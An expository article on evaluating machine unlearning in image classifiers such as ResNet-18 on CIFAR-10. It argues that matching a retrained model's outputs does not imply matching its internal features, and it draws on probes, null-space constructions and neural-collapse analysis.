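# Matching outputs and matching features in machine unlearning

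## Machine unlearning, features and outputs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term and gave three reasons for wanting it: privacy, security and usability. Users may withdraw their data, or learn that a model leaks private facts about the people in its training set. Attackers may plant bad examples in the training data of a spam or malware detector, and their influence has to be removed before anyone can trust the detector again. Incorrect data can also make a system less useful. A member of Cao and Yang's lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for a television quiz show, and Google Now kept sending the owner news about the show even after he deleted the search record. Privacy laws such as the European GDPR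 and California's CCPA also let people demand that their data be deleted. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, interpret this duty as covering both the data and models derived from it.

Deleting the examples and retraining from scratch works, but it is slow. Cao and Yang studied a JavaScript malware detector that needed more than a day of retraining to remove a polluted sample. Most researchers therefore look for a faster, approximate method, and they compare three networks to test it. The original model was trained on all the data. The retrained model was trained from scratch on only the retain set, which is the data left after the forget set is removed. The unlearned model is the original after the approximate method has altered it, and researchers hope it ends up like the retrained model. They can train the retrained model for comparison on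 a small benchmark, but in real use, anyone who had it would not need unlearning.

The criterion for success depends on what the forget set contains. In class forgetting it contains every example of a class, and in sample forgetting it contains individual examples from classes that remain. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tested both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they removed a whole class, the retrained model got 100% of the forget set wrong because it had never trained on that label. When they removed only 100 images from a class, the retrained model got 19.3% of them wrong, close to its 14.6% error on ordinary test images. Chundawat and colleagues give the example of a network that has lost its pictures of Boeing planes. It should still call most of them aeroplanes, because it has learned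 from other aeroplanes, and calling them mushrooms would reveal that somebody had tampered with it.

### A classifier in two parts

The running case is ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. It converts an image x into 512 numbers, the activations of the last layer before the output. These are the image's features, and the part of the network that computes them is the feature extractor h. A single linear layer, the head g, then forms ten weighted sums of the features, one score per class. The whole classifier is

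f(x) = g(h(x)), with g(h(x)) = W h(x) + b,

where W is a 10 × 512 matrix and b is a list of ten offsets. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. The head holds 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million adjustable weights, so nearly all of the computation happens in h. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use this notation, and Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, cut ResNet-18 at the same place.

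### Objectives computed from the predictions

The common approximate methods start from the original weights and train a little further on a new loss. In an output-only objective, that loss depends only on the network's predictions.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Ordinary training lowers this number, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Since nothing in that objective protects the other data, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed NegGrad+, which mixes in normal training on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) controls the mix with one weight β:

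β × (mean loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (mean loss on the forget set).

This reduces to fine-tuning on the retain set when β = 1 and to gradient ascent when β = 0. In both cases, each image's loss depends only on the probability of the correct class.

Random labelling gives each forget image a random wrong label and trains on it with cross-entropy, so the loss depends on the probability of that wrong class. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restricts which weights can change during this training. It computes the gradient of the forget-set loss with respect to every weight of the original model and freezes the weights with small gradients (half of them, if the threshold is the median). It then runs random labelling on the remaining weights, with an added loss term for the retain set. Although the mask limits which weights are updated, the loss still depends only on class probabilities.

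SCRUB, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, compares whole sets of probabilities. A frozen copy of the original model is the "teacher", and a second copy, the "student", undergoes training. For an image x the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, d(x) = Σ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)), where p(k) and q(k) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class k. Training minimises

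α × (mean d on the retain set) + γ × (mean cross-entropy on the retain set) − (mean d on the forget set),

where α and γ are weights that the user sets. The two aims interfere and the loss oscillates, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

The incompetent-teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues pulls the student's probabilities on the forget set towards those of a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing. On a small part of the retain set, it pulls them towards the original model's. Both loss terms are KL divergences between ten-number outputs, and the method is meant to make predictions on forgotten images random instead of reliably wrong.

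None of these losses includes h(x) directly. The features usually change anyway, because backpropagation carries the error through the head into every earlier layer. For cross-entropy with target probabilities t, the gradient at the features is Wᵀ(p(x) − t), and the chain rule carries it back to the first convolution, although SalUn updates only the unfrozen weights. But the losses depend on the features only through the ten probabilities, and no term compares the features with those of a retrained model.

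### Tests that use the outputs

One standard test of unlearning measures the model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and fresh test images. Each accuracy should be close to the retrained model's. The other standard test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to decide from a model's behaviour whether an example was in the training data. This works because networks tend to have lower loss and higher confidence on images they have trained on.

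Sepahvand and colleagues describe two versions in common use. One trains a small classifier to tell forget images from test images by their loss under the unlearned model, and if it does no better than 50%, the forgotten images look like unseen ones. The other trains a classifier on the model's confidence, with training images against test images, and then counts how many forget images it takes for unseen. Fan and colleagues report a score of the confidence type in their main experiment, in which they removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18:

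| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forget images taken for unseen (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 12.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.3 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 92.4 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 37.4 | 2.6 |
| SalUn | 97.2 | 99.6 | 93.9 | 14.4 | 2.7 |

In this run, gradient ascent barely changed the model's behaviour on the forget set. Random labelling came within about two points of the retrained model on all three accuracies but overshot badly on membership inference, where the attack classified almost three times as many forgotten images as "unseen" as it did with the retrained model. SalUn was closest to the retrained model overall and took about a sixteenth of the time needed for retraining.

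Unlearning that overshoots can make forgotten images easier to identify than no unlearning at all. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, the loss-based attack identified forgotten images with 65.3% accuracy on the original model and 78.0% after SCRUB, against 54.0% for the retrained model. The loss on those images had become conspicuously high. Golatkar and colleagues had already called this the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. To correct it, Kurmanji and colleagues "rewind" the network. They save it after every epoch, measure the final version's error on held-out images from the same distribution as the forget set, and return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy to 58.7%. They also adapted a stronger attack, LiRA, which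 still works from the outputs. It trains many imitation models to learn how confident a network typically is on a given image after forgetting it and when it was never trained on it.

### How matching outputs became the goal

Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained one on every possible input. They measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two systems agree. Three of their four systems scored 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter, scored 99.4%. They inferred from equal predictions that nobody could discover the deleted data, even by observing the system's features.

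That belief was reasonable for the systems they had in mind. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, consists of counts, and subtracting the deleted example from them gives exactly the model that retraining would give, with the same internals and outputs. In their paper, "features" are attributes of the input that the system selects, such as properties of a script. A deep network has no such counts, and it learns its features from the data.

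In 2019, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto set a much stricter standard for deep networks. They wanted the distribution of the altered weights to be indistinguishable from that of a model trained without the forget set, so that no calculation on the weights could reveal anything about that set. Their opening example is a digit recogniser that has supposedly forgotten the digit 9 and now returns nine scores instead of ten. It labels every image of a 9 as some other digit, but it may still hold information about 9s and merely suppress it at the output. They included this method among their baselines as "hiding", which deletes one row of the head and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Hiding produced 100% error on a forgotten class, exactly matching the retrained model.

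Weights turned out to be an awkward target. As the same three researchers explained a few months later, in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), a deep network has a large set of weight settings that give the same activations on all test samples. Where training lands within that set can depend on the deleted data even though it makes no difference to behaviour. They proposed to study forgetting at the final activations, with an attacker in mind who can only send images to the model and look at what comes back. Let Y be some fact about the forget set D that the attacker wants, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

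I(Y; outputs) ≤ I(D; outputs) ≤ I(D; weights).

An attacker who sees only outputs cannot learn more than one who holds the weights, and for a limited number of queries, the bound on what the outputs reveal is far smaller than the bound for the weights. The paper also shows how to estimate the bound for outputs by comparing the model's activations with those of a reference model trained without D. If the two sets of activations are identical, they contain no information about D. "Final activations" means the class scores or probabilities, f(x) in the notation above, which are one layer after the 512 features.

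Output matching thus had theoretical support, but only conditionally, as Golatkar and colleagues made clear. They wrote that simply hiding a class output "is not proper forgetting", because the information is still in the model. They also warned that a carefully crafted query might extract a good deal of information even where the activations look similar.

Later work mostly kept the comparison but dropped the warning. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, describe the result as a practical compromise. "Strong" unlearning requires a model indistinguishable from the retrained one, but researchers test "weak" unlearning, the similarity of predictions, as a proxy. The compromise is understandable because distances between weights take a lot of computation and are unreliable. Even two training runs on the same data produce different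 weights. In 2026, Yong and colleagues described low forget accuracy, high retain accuracy and low membership inference as the field's default sign of success. The methods have not changed much either. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (November 2026) still uses NegGrad+, random labels, SCRUB and a simplified SalUn as baselines. All except SCRUB reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to below 1% on two small image datasets.

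### The linear probe

Examining h requires a different tool, usually the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled images through it and records their features, then trains a new linear classifier to predict the labels from those features alone and measures its accuracy on held-back images. High accuracy means that flat boundaries in feature space separate the classes, so the class information is present and easy to extract. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the features may contain it in a form that no linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio found that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers, and that probes can reveal problems that the loss and error rate do not show.

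To test unlearning, the experimenter includes the forgotten class among the probe's labels. The probe replaces the old head, so any changes unlearning made to that head don't affect the probe's accuracy. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that, for one forgotten class, the unlearned model scores 2% and a probe on its features scores 78%. The probe's score should be compared with that of a probe on a model retrained without that class, since features learned from the other classes may partly separate it anyway.

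Suppose an unlearned ResNet-18 gives the same ten probabilities as a retrained one on every image that anyone checks. It passes all the output tests, including membership inference, but the two models may still differ internally.

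## Why equal outputs do not imply equal features

Write hᵣ and Wᵣ for the retrained model's feature extractor and head, hᵤ and Wᵤ for the unlearned model's, and S for the images on which somebody compares the two. The models have output agreement on S if they give the same probabilities for every image:

softmax(fᵤ(x)) = softmax(fᵣ(x)) for every x in S.

They have feature agreement on S if a single rotation or reflection Q of the feature space turns one model's features into the other's:

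hᵤ(x) = Q hᵣ(x) for every x in S.

Q changes the coordinates but preserves all distances and angles between images. Both definitions depend on S, so two models can agree on every forget and retain image and still differ on others.

Yong and colleagues use looser versions that compare distributions instead of comparing image by image. A model achieves "output forgetting" if its outputs have about the same distribution as a retrained model's on the forget set and also on the retain set. Their stricter criterion requires the same match for features. It also requires the changes that unlearning made to the original model's features to have about the same distribution as the changes retraining makes.

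The argument against inferring feature agreement from output agreement runs as follows:

1. The head computes the outputs from the features alone.
2. Many different feature vectors give the same output.
3. A test that uses only outputs therefore cannot distinguish those vectors.
4. An unlearned model's features can differ from a retrained model's in just this way, and can do so only for the forgotten images.
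5. Anyone who sees the features can then learn something about the forget set that no output shows.

Output tests cannot show that two networks have the same features, because the form of the network allows different features to produce equal outputs. This can be proved mathematically, but only experiments can show whether it happens in real unlearned models.

### From features to outputs

A general result called the data processing inequality covers the direction that does work. Passing two distributions through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart. The proof is short if "distance" means total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Take an event about the outputs, such as "the probability of *aeroplane* is above 0.9". This is also an event about the features, because it happens exactly when the features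 lie in the region that the head maps above 0.9. So every gap that somebody can find in the outputs is already a gap in the features. The features also allow events that match no output event. For a shared head, then,

distance between the output distributions ≤ distance between the feature distributions.

The KL divergence obeys the same inequality, and Golatkar and colleagues' bounds on what outputs and weights can reveal are of the same kind. Sepahvand and colleagues apply the inequality to unlearning and conclude that comparing losses can make unlearning look more successful than comparing weights does. Each processing step, from features to scores, probabilities, loss and accuracy, can lose more information.

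If the feature distributions are identical, the right-hand side is zero and so is the left. Feature agreement under a shared head therefore gives output agreement. The shared head is essential, since two models with identical features and different heads can disagree on every image. If the features match only after a rotation Q, the heads have to match through the same rotation, Wᵤ = WᵣQᵀ. When both parts are merely close, and leaving out the offsets, the gap in scores satisfies

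|Wᵤhᵤ(x) − Wᵣhᵣ(x)| ≤ ‖Wᵤ‖ · |hᵤ(x) − hᵣ(x)| + ‖Wᵤ − Wᵣ‖ · |hᵣ(x)|.

The first term on the right is small if the features are close, and the second is small if the heads are close. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) proves a similar bound for its method, LOFT, which projects the features onto a learned subspace. The expected gap between LOFT's outputs and the retrained model's is small if the subspace is good and the original and retrained models, including their heads, are already close.

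The output distance puts no such upper bound on the feature distance. The inequality still holds when the output distance is zero and the feature distance is as large as it can be.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a network has two features instead of 512 and its head uses only the first, so the score is 1 × (first coordinate) + 0 × (second coordinate).

| Samples | Retrained model's features | Unlearned model's features | Score in both models |
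|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| Forgotten | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 |

Suppose an attacker is given equal numbers of forgotten and unseen samples and tries to tell them apart. Because all the outputs are identical, an attacker who sees only the unlearned model's outputs can do no better than guess. An attacker who sees the features can separate the two groups perfectly, because the second coordinate is above 0.5 for every forgotten sample and for no unseen one. In the retrained model, no sample meets this condition. On the forgotten samples, the total variation distance between the two models is 0 for the outputs and 1, the maximum, for the features.

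Changing coordinates cannot remove this difference. The retrained model maps forgotten and unseen samples to the same point, while the unlearned model maps them to two different points. A function cannot send one point to two places, so no function, linear or nonlinear, can turn the retrained model's features into the unlearned model's.

### The existence theorem

Yong and colleagues proved that the same thing is possible in larger classifiers. According to their theorem, there can be an unlearned model whose outputs equal the retrained model's on every training image, while its features have a different distribution on the forget set or the retain set. The proof builds one:

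1. Take a retrained model with a linear head W, and suppose that W ignores some direction, meaning that Wz = 0 for some vector z that is not zero.
2. Give the unlearned model the same head. Let its features be hᵣ(x) + z for every forget image and hᵣ(x) for every retain image.
3. On a forget image its scores are W(hᵣ(x) + z) = Whᵣ(x) + Wz = Whᵣ(x), which are the retrained model's scores. On a retain image nothing has changed.
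4. The average feature vector of the forget images has moved by z. Two distributions with different averages are different distributions, so the features do not match.

Another proposition in the same paper shows that a linear test can detect the difference. The test can use any vector w for which w·z is not zero, such as z itself. The value of w·h(x) then shifts by the fixed amount w·z on every forget image. Whether this shift can identify individual images depends on how much w·h(x) already varies. A shift of 1 separates the groups perfectly if w·h(x) varies by 0.01 within each group, but is almost useless if it varies by 10. However, adding any multiple of z also leaves the head's output unchanged, so the construction works with a shift of any size.

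The theorem is modest, as Yong and colleagues say. Its proof treats the feature extractor as an arbitrary function and involves no unlearning algorithm. The difference it constructs is also a special case, because the features of all forget images shift by the same amount. Many similarity scores first subtract the average feature vector of the images being compared. If those are only forget images, the subtraction removes the shift and the models look identical. In the two-coordinate example, each model maps all forgotten samples to a single point, so subtracting the average leaves nothing to compare. The difference reappears when the comparison includes retained or unseen images.

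### How many directions the outputs leave free

The proof needs one nonzero direction z that the head ignores, meaning Wz = 0. The ResNet-18 head on CIFAR-10 has at least 502 independent directions of this kind, because Wz = 0 is a system of ten linear equations in 512 unknowns.

Softmax adds one more direction in which the features can change without affecting the probabilities. Adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in the features that raises every score equally has no effect on them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the probabilities depend only on the differences between the head's rows. Subtracting one row from the other nine gives nine equations, which leave at least 503 directions free. The number of dimensions that do affect the probabilities, called the model's effective complexity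 in the paper, is at most nine here. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same network has at least 413 free directions, and a ResNet-50, with its 2,048 features, has at least 1,949.

A network may use only part of the room these figures measure. Its features may hardly vary along most of those directions, and any variation there may be unrelated to the forget set.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that equal probabilities fix the features up to an invertible linear map when there are more classes than features and the rows of the head are varied enough. For any two classes A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (w_A − w_B)·h(x), where w_A and w_B are the corresponding rows of the head (offsets left out again). If two models give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both, so each pair of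 classes gives one equation relating their features. With 512 pairs whose row differences are linearly independent in both models, there are enough equations to solve for all 512 features. The solution has the form hᵤ(x) = A hᵣ(x), with one matrix A for all images. This takes at least 513 classes, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes can meet the condition, but a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10 cannot. Most language models can also meet it, because their vocabularies are larger than their hidden states.

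Even then, the result needs exactly equal probabilities, and tests of unlearning only ever find approximate agreement. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have very different features. In their two-dimensional construction, the classes' head vectors are arranged like spokes of equal length around a hub, and each image's features point roughly along the spoke of its own class. A second model rearranges the classes so that neighbouring classes are no longer next to each other. For a suitable rearrangement, no linear map turns one model's features into the other's. The probabilities differ at first, because each model gives a little probability to the classes on the spokes nearest the correct one. But as all the spokes get longer, softmax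 gives almost all the probability to the correct class in both models, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero even though neither model's features change.

The construction matters for image classifiers because well-trained ones are usually very confident. Nielsen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and found that some with about equal performance had substantially different features, apparently through a similar mechanism. They also defined another distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across images and classes, and proved that a small distance limits how dissimilar the features can be. Logarithms preserve the differences between very small probabilities, which the KL divergence mostly averages away. But the theorem requires a head that uses every direction of the feature space, so it does not constrain the 503 free directions of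 the running case.

### What counts as the same features

The definition of feature agreement allows a rotation because the numbering and orientation of features are partly arbitrary. In the simplest case, given by Roeder and colleagues, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits, and there is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same one.

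Rotating the features can also leave the outputs unchanged. If h(x) becomes Qh(x) and the head's weights W become WQᵀ, where Q is a rotation matrix, the scores are still WQᵀQh(x) = Wh(x). A linear probe trained on the rotated features can draw the same boundaries as one trained on the original features.

The raw distance between two models' features is a poor measure of whether the features match. If two models differ only by a swap of neurons, an image can have features (3, 0) in one and (0, 3) in the other. These are 4.2 apart, although the models are the same in every respect that matters. Conversely, the features of two models can be a tiny distance apart and still be perfectly separable, if the features within each model vary even less. Distances between weights are worse. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) uses the small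 network f(x) = abx, with weights a and b. When a is 1,000, changing b from 1 to 1.01 moves the weights by only 0.01 but changes the output for x = 1 from 1,000 to 1,010. The weight pairs (1000, 1) and (1, 1000) are more than 1,400 apart but compute the same function.

Sepahvand and colleagues align the two networks' neurons before they measure weight distance. They use Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that looks for the permutation that brings the networks' weights or activations closest together. This removes the arbitrary numbering of neurons but not the kind of trade-off between layers seen in the network abx. The second part of Yong and colleagues' stricter criterion has a similar weakness. It compares the directions in which features have moved, and those directions mean the same thing in two models only if the models share coordinates. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks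 from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so shared coordinates are plausible in that experiment. Networks trained from unrelated random weights would not have them.

Inner products avoid the problem because rotations leave them unchanged. For n images, the Gram matrix is the n × n table whose entries are h(xᵢ)·h(xⱼ). Two models have equal Gram matrices on S exactly when a rotation or reflection links their features, which is feature agreement as defined above. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) compares models through Gram matrices, after subtracting the average feature vector. For one unseen and one forgotten sample in the two-coordinate example, all four entries of the uncentred Gram matrix are 0.04 in the retrained model, while the forgotten sample's inner product with itself is 1.04 in the unlearned model.

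Researchers disagree about whether a measure of feature similarity should ignore more than rotations. Applying any invertible matrix A to the features leaves the outputs unchanged if the head W becomes WA⁻¹, and Nielsen and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave a model's probabilities unchanged. For the models they study, those changes are the invertible linear maps, including those that stretch one direction and shrink another. If an unlearning method shrinks the coordinate that identifies forgotten samples from 1 to 0.001, a threshold of 0.0005 still finds every one of them. A measure that ignores stretching would correctly show no loss, so it suits the question of whether the information exists at all. But a new head would need a weight a thousand times larger to make the same use of that coordinate, and ordinary training would be slow to find it,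 so a measure that ignores only rotations is better suited to questions about what later training will do with the features.

### Does training find such models?

One objection to the theorem is that training may never reach a model constructed on paper. Theory partly answers this objection for plain differences in features. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyses a linear network in which a matrix E computes the features and a linear head W follows, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Throughout training, EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value. Two runs from independent random weights start with different values of this matrix and so end with different values, even if both reach the lowest possible loss on the same data. With probability one, the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between their features is below 1. CKA is a similarity score that equals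 1 only if the features' centred Gram matrices match up to overall scale.

Real training takes finite steps, which can affect the solution it reaches. The same work cites a proof by Ziyin and Chuang that, in certain deep linear networks, stochastic gradient descent with finite steps favours solutions that agree up to a rotation. It is unclear how far either result applies to a ResNet.

Models retrained from different random starting weights also differ from each other, and these differences are not evidence about the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues found that their size depends on the architecture. With ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, independently retrained models were much more similar to a retrained reference than any unlearned model was. With ResNet-56, retrained models varied so much that a model unlearned with the AMUN method was as close to the reference as another retrained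 model was, or slightly closer. A difference from a single retrained model is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has failed.

To settle the objection, evidence must show that the unlearned model lies outside the normal spread of retrained models and that the difference carries information about the forget set. To measure the spread, Yong and colleagues retrained ten ResNet-18s with different random seeds and resampled them 10,000 times. They count a mismatch as detected only if the unlearned model falls outside the retrained range in at least 95% of the resamples. On the forget images, pairs of retrained models had a CKA of 0.78 to 0.84. SCRUB averaged 0.52, even though its forget accuracy was 0%.

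The SCRUB result meets only one of the two conditions. A linear probe recovered the forgotten class from SCRUB's features with 46.0% accuracy, against 45.1% for a retrained model, so SCRUB's features were unusual but, on that test, no more informative. Showing residual information requires separate evidence, such as a probe or an attack that does clearly better on the unlearned model than on retrained ones.

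### Does a difference that the head ignores matter?

The other objection is that hidden differences exist but are harmless. In the two-coordinate example, the head multiplies the second coordinate by zero, so that coordinate's value may seem irrelevant.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine a related problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Researchers often study a network by overwriting some of its activations, which can produce activations that never occur naturally. The paper calls the directions that don't affect a weight matrix's output its null space, and describes a change within it as harmless to the matrix's computation. But it also describes harm as "claim dependent". A change in the null space alters the individual products of weights and activations while leaving their sums the same, so it could invalidate a claim about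 those products.

Grant and colleagues also extend the idea of a null space from a matrix to any function, such as all the remaining layers of a network. A change is hidden on a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the function's output the same. With a linear head, a hidden change stays hidden whatever activations it is added to. With several nonlinear layers, a change may be hidden on every tested example but alter the output on another. They built synthetic networks in which this happens. So when researchers compare features from an earlier layer, a difference that has no effect on the test images is weaker evidence of harmlessness than a difference in the null space of the final head.

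A claim of unlearning can mean that the deployed classifier's predictions will not reveal the forgotten images, or that the model no longer holds information about those images. A difference in the null space does not affect the first claim, but the two-coordinate example contradicts the second.

Alkhatib and colleagues think unlearning should make claims about a model's predictions, backed by statistical guarantees on outputs, such as a limit on how often the model leaks private information. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it than one that never trained on the data but might reveal private facts anyway. They add that internal states are hard to interpret and, without an analysis of outputs, provide little evidence about the risk to users. They mainly object to judging unlearning by closeness to a retrained model in weight space,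 and the arithmetic of abx supports that objection. Their case against comparing features is weaker, because a guarantee on outputs applies to people who receive outputs and cannot rule out a null-space difference, which does not affect outputs.

Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough against an attacker who can only query the model, but they note that some models are released with open weights and some auditors can inspect a network's internals. A hidden difference in features can also affect predictions if the head changes, and Dolgova and colleagues proved that a single training step on the head can be enough. In the two-coordinate example, a step on one forgotten sample gives the second coordinate a nonzero weight in the unlearned model but leaves that weight at zero in the retrained model.

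The answer to this objection therefore depends on whether outsiders can obtain the features and whether anyone will train the model further. If outsiders can obtain the features, the deciding experiment is to attack them and run the same attack on retrained models as a control. If someone will train the model further, the deciding experiment is to train the unlearned and retrained models on the same new data and compare their behaviour. If a classifier stays behind an interface that returns only probabilities and nobody will train it again, a difference in the null space of its head does not harm the people whose data it was supposed to forget.

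## How training on outputs leaves the forgotten class in the features

Jeon and colleagues built an unlearned model that keeps every one of its old features on purpose. Jeon and colleagues call the method head distillation. It freezes the original model's feature extractor h and trains only the head, which in the running case of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 leaves 5,130 adjustable weights. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

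1. Take the original model's ten class scores.
2. Replace the forgotten class's score with minus infinity. Softmax then gives that class a probability of zero and shares the rest among the other nine classes in their old proportions.
3. Train the head to reproduce these probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss.

The altered probabilities are a cheap guess at what a retrained model would output.

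Head distillation took 6.2 seconds. The five methods in the main comparison (fine-tuning on the retain set, random labels, gradient ascent, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse, which adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero) took between 177 and 386 seconds, and retraining took more than two and a half hours. All six methods misclassified every example of the forgotten class. On membership inference, head distillation's score was 8.6 percentage points from the retrained model's, while the other five were 9.1 to 14.7 points away. It came second to ℓ1-sparse on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities with the retrained model's using a symmetric version of KL divergence. Its test accuracy was 95.2%, against 95.6% after retraining.

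In a larger comparison of thirteen methods, one that leaves the feature extractor unchanged came closer to the retrained model on membership inference than nine of the others. The three methods that did better all change the feature extractor. A good score on these tests is therefore no evidence that a model's features have changed.

Most ordinary unlearning methods can change all 11 million weights, so the head distillation result may not apply to them. Jeon and colleagues tested this by freezing each unlearned model's feature extractor and training a new, randomly initialised head on 2% of the training data. SalUn, random labels and the incompetent teacher all left the forgotten class easy to recover. With their features, the new head classified more than 82% of the class's test images correctly, compared with at most 41% with a retrained model's features.

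### Neural collapse

Why changing the head is enough becomes clearer from the shape that features take late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. Across three network architectures and seven image datasets, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

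1. The features of all training images in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
2. The class means spread out symmetrically. Once the overall mean has been subtracted, they have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that allows this. With C classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1). Three classes point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart, and ten classes are about 96° apart.
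3. Each class's weight vector in the head, its row of W, lines up with that class's mean.
4. The head's decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

The arrangement in the second step is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its class means add up to zero, which matters in the derivation below.

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, checked the angles between weight vectors in their own classifiers before using the same theory for unlearning. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of tissue images, the average angle was almost exactly ideal. This is weaker support than it sounds, because any C equal-length vectors that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), however unevenly they are arranged. The spread of the angles is a better test.

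The fourth property also provides a test for unlearned models. Nearest-class-centre accuracy is the share of images whose features lie closest to the mean of their own class. It doesn't use the head and, unlike a linear probe, needs no training. A high score means the class still forms a compact group, whereas a probe can score highly on any group that a flat boundary can separate.

### What gradient ascent does to the head

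In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used neural collapse to analyse NegGrad, a loss of the same kind as NegGrad+. They assumed that the original model had fully collapsed and that its class means stayed fixed during unlearning, so every image of class i has the same features, μᵢ, and only the head can change.

Let F be the forgotten class and K the number of classes, and leave out the head's offsets. The loss to minimise is

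(mean loss on the retained classes) − s × (loss on class F) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where s sets the strength of the ascent and λ is ordinary weight decay, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Gao and colleagues' proof has s = 1. Keeping s adjustable makes it possible to see what happens to the retained classes.

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to one class's weight vector is (probability given to that class − target) × features. Let p be the probability that the model gives to class F on forgotten images, and q the probability that it gives to class F on retained images. By symmetry, q is the same for every retained class. The gradient for F's weight vector w_F has three parts:

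- Each retained class i contributes qμᵢ/(K − 1). Because all the class means add up to zero, the retained means add up to −μ_F, and these contributions come to −qμ_F/(K − 1).
- The forgotten class would contribute (p − 1)μ_F in normal training. Ascent reverses the sign, which gives s(1 − p)μ_F.
- Weight decay contributes λw_F.

At a minimum the three add up to zero, so

λ w_F = −[s(1 − p) − q/(K − 1)] μ_F.

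If the bracket is positive, w_F points exactly opposite to the mean of its own class, and forgotten images score lower for class F than for any other class. The bracket is always positive when s = 1, but it can be negative when the ascent is very weak.

A similar calculation for a retained class j gives a weight vector that is a positive multiple of μⱼ plus a positive multiple of μ_F. The retained classes' vectors are therefore tilted towards the forgotten class's mean, so the images that now score low for F are classified as retained classes.

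### Three classes

Take classes A, B and C, with means of length 1 at 120° to one another, so that the inner product of two different means is −1/2. With λ = 0.1, ordinary training on all three classes makes each weight vector 1.22 times its class mean. Now forget class A with s = 0.2. Solving the equations numerically gives

w_A = −0.31 μ_A, w_B = 1.74 μ_B + 1.02 μ_A, w_C = 1.74 μ_C + 1.02 μ_A.

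| Images of class | Scores for A, B, C before | Scores for A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| A (forgotten) | 1.22, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.31, 0.16, 0.16 |
| B | −0.61, 1.22, −0.61 | 0.16, 1.22, −1.38 |
| C | −0.61, −0.61, 1.22 | 0.16, −1.38, 1.22 |

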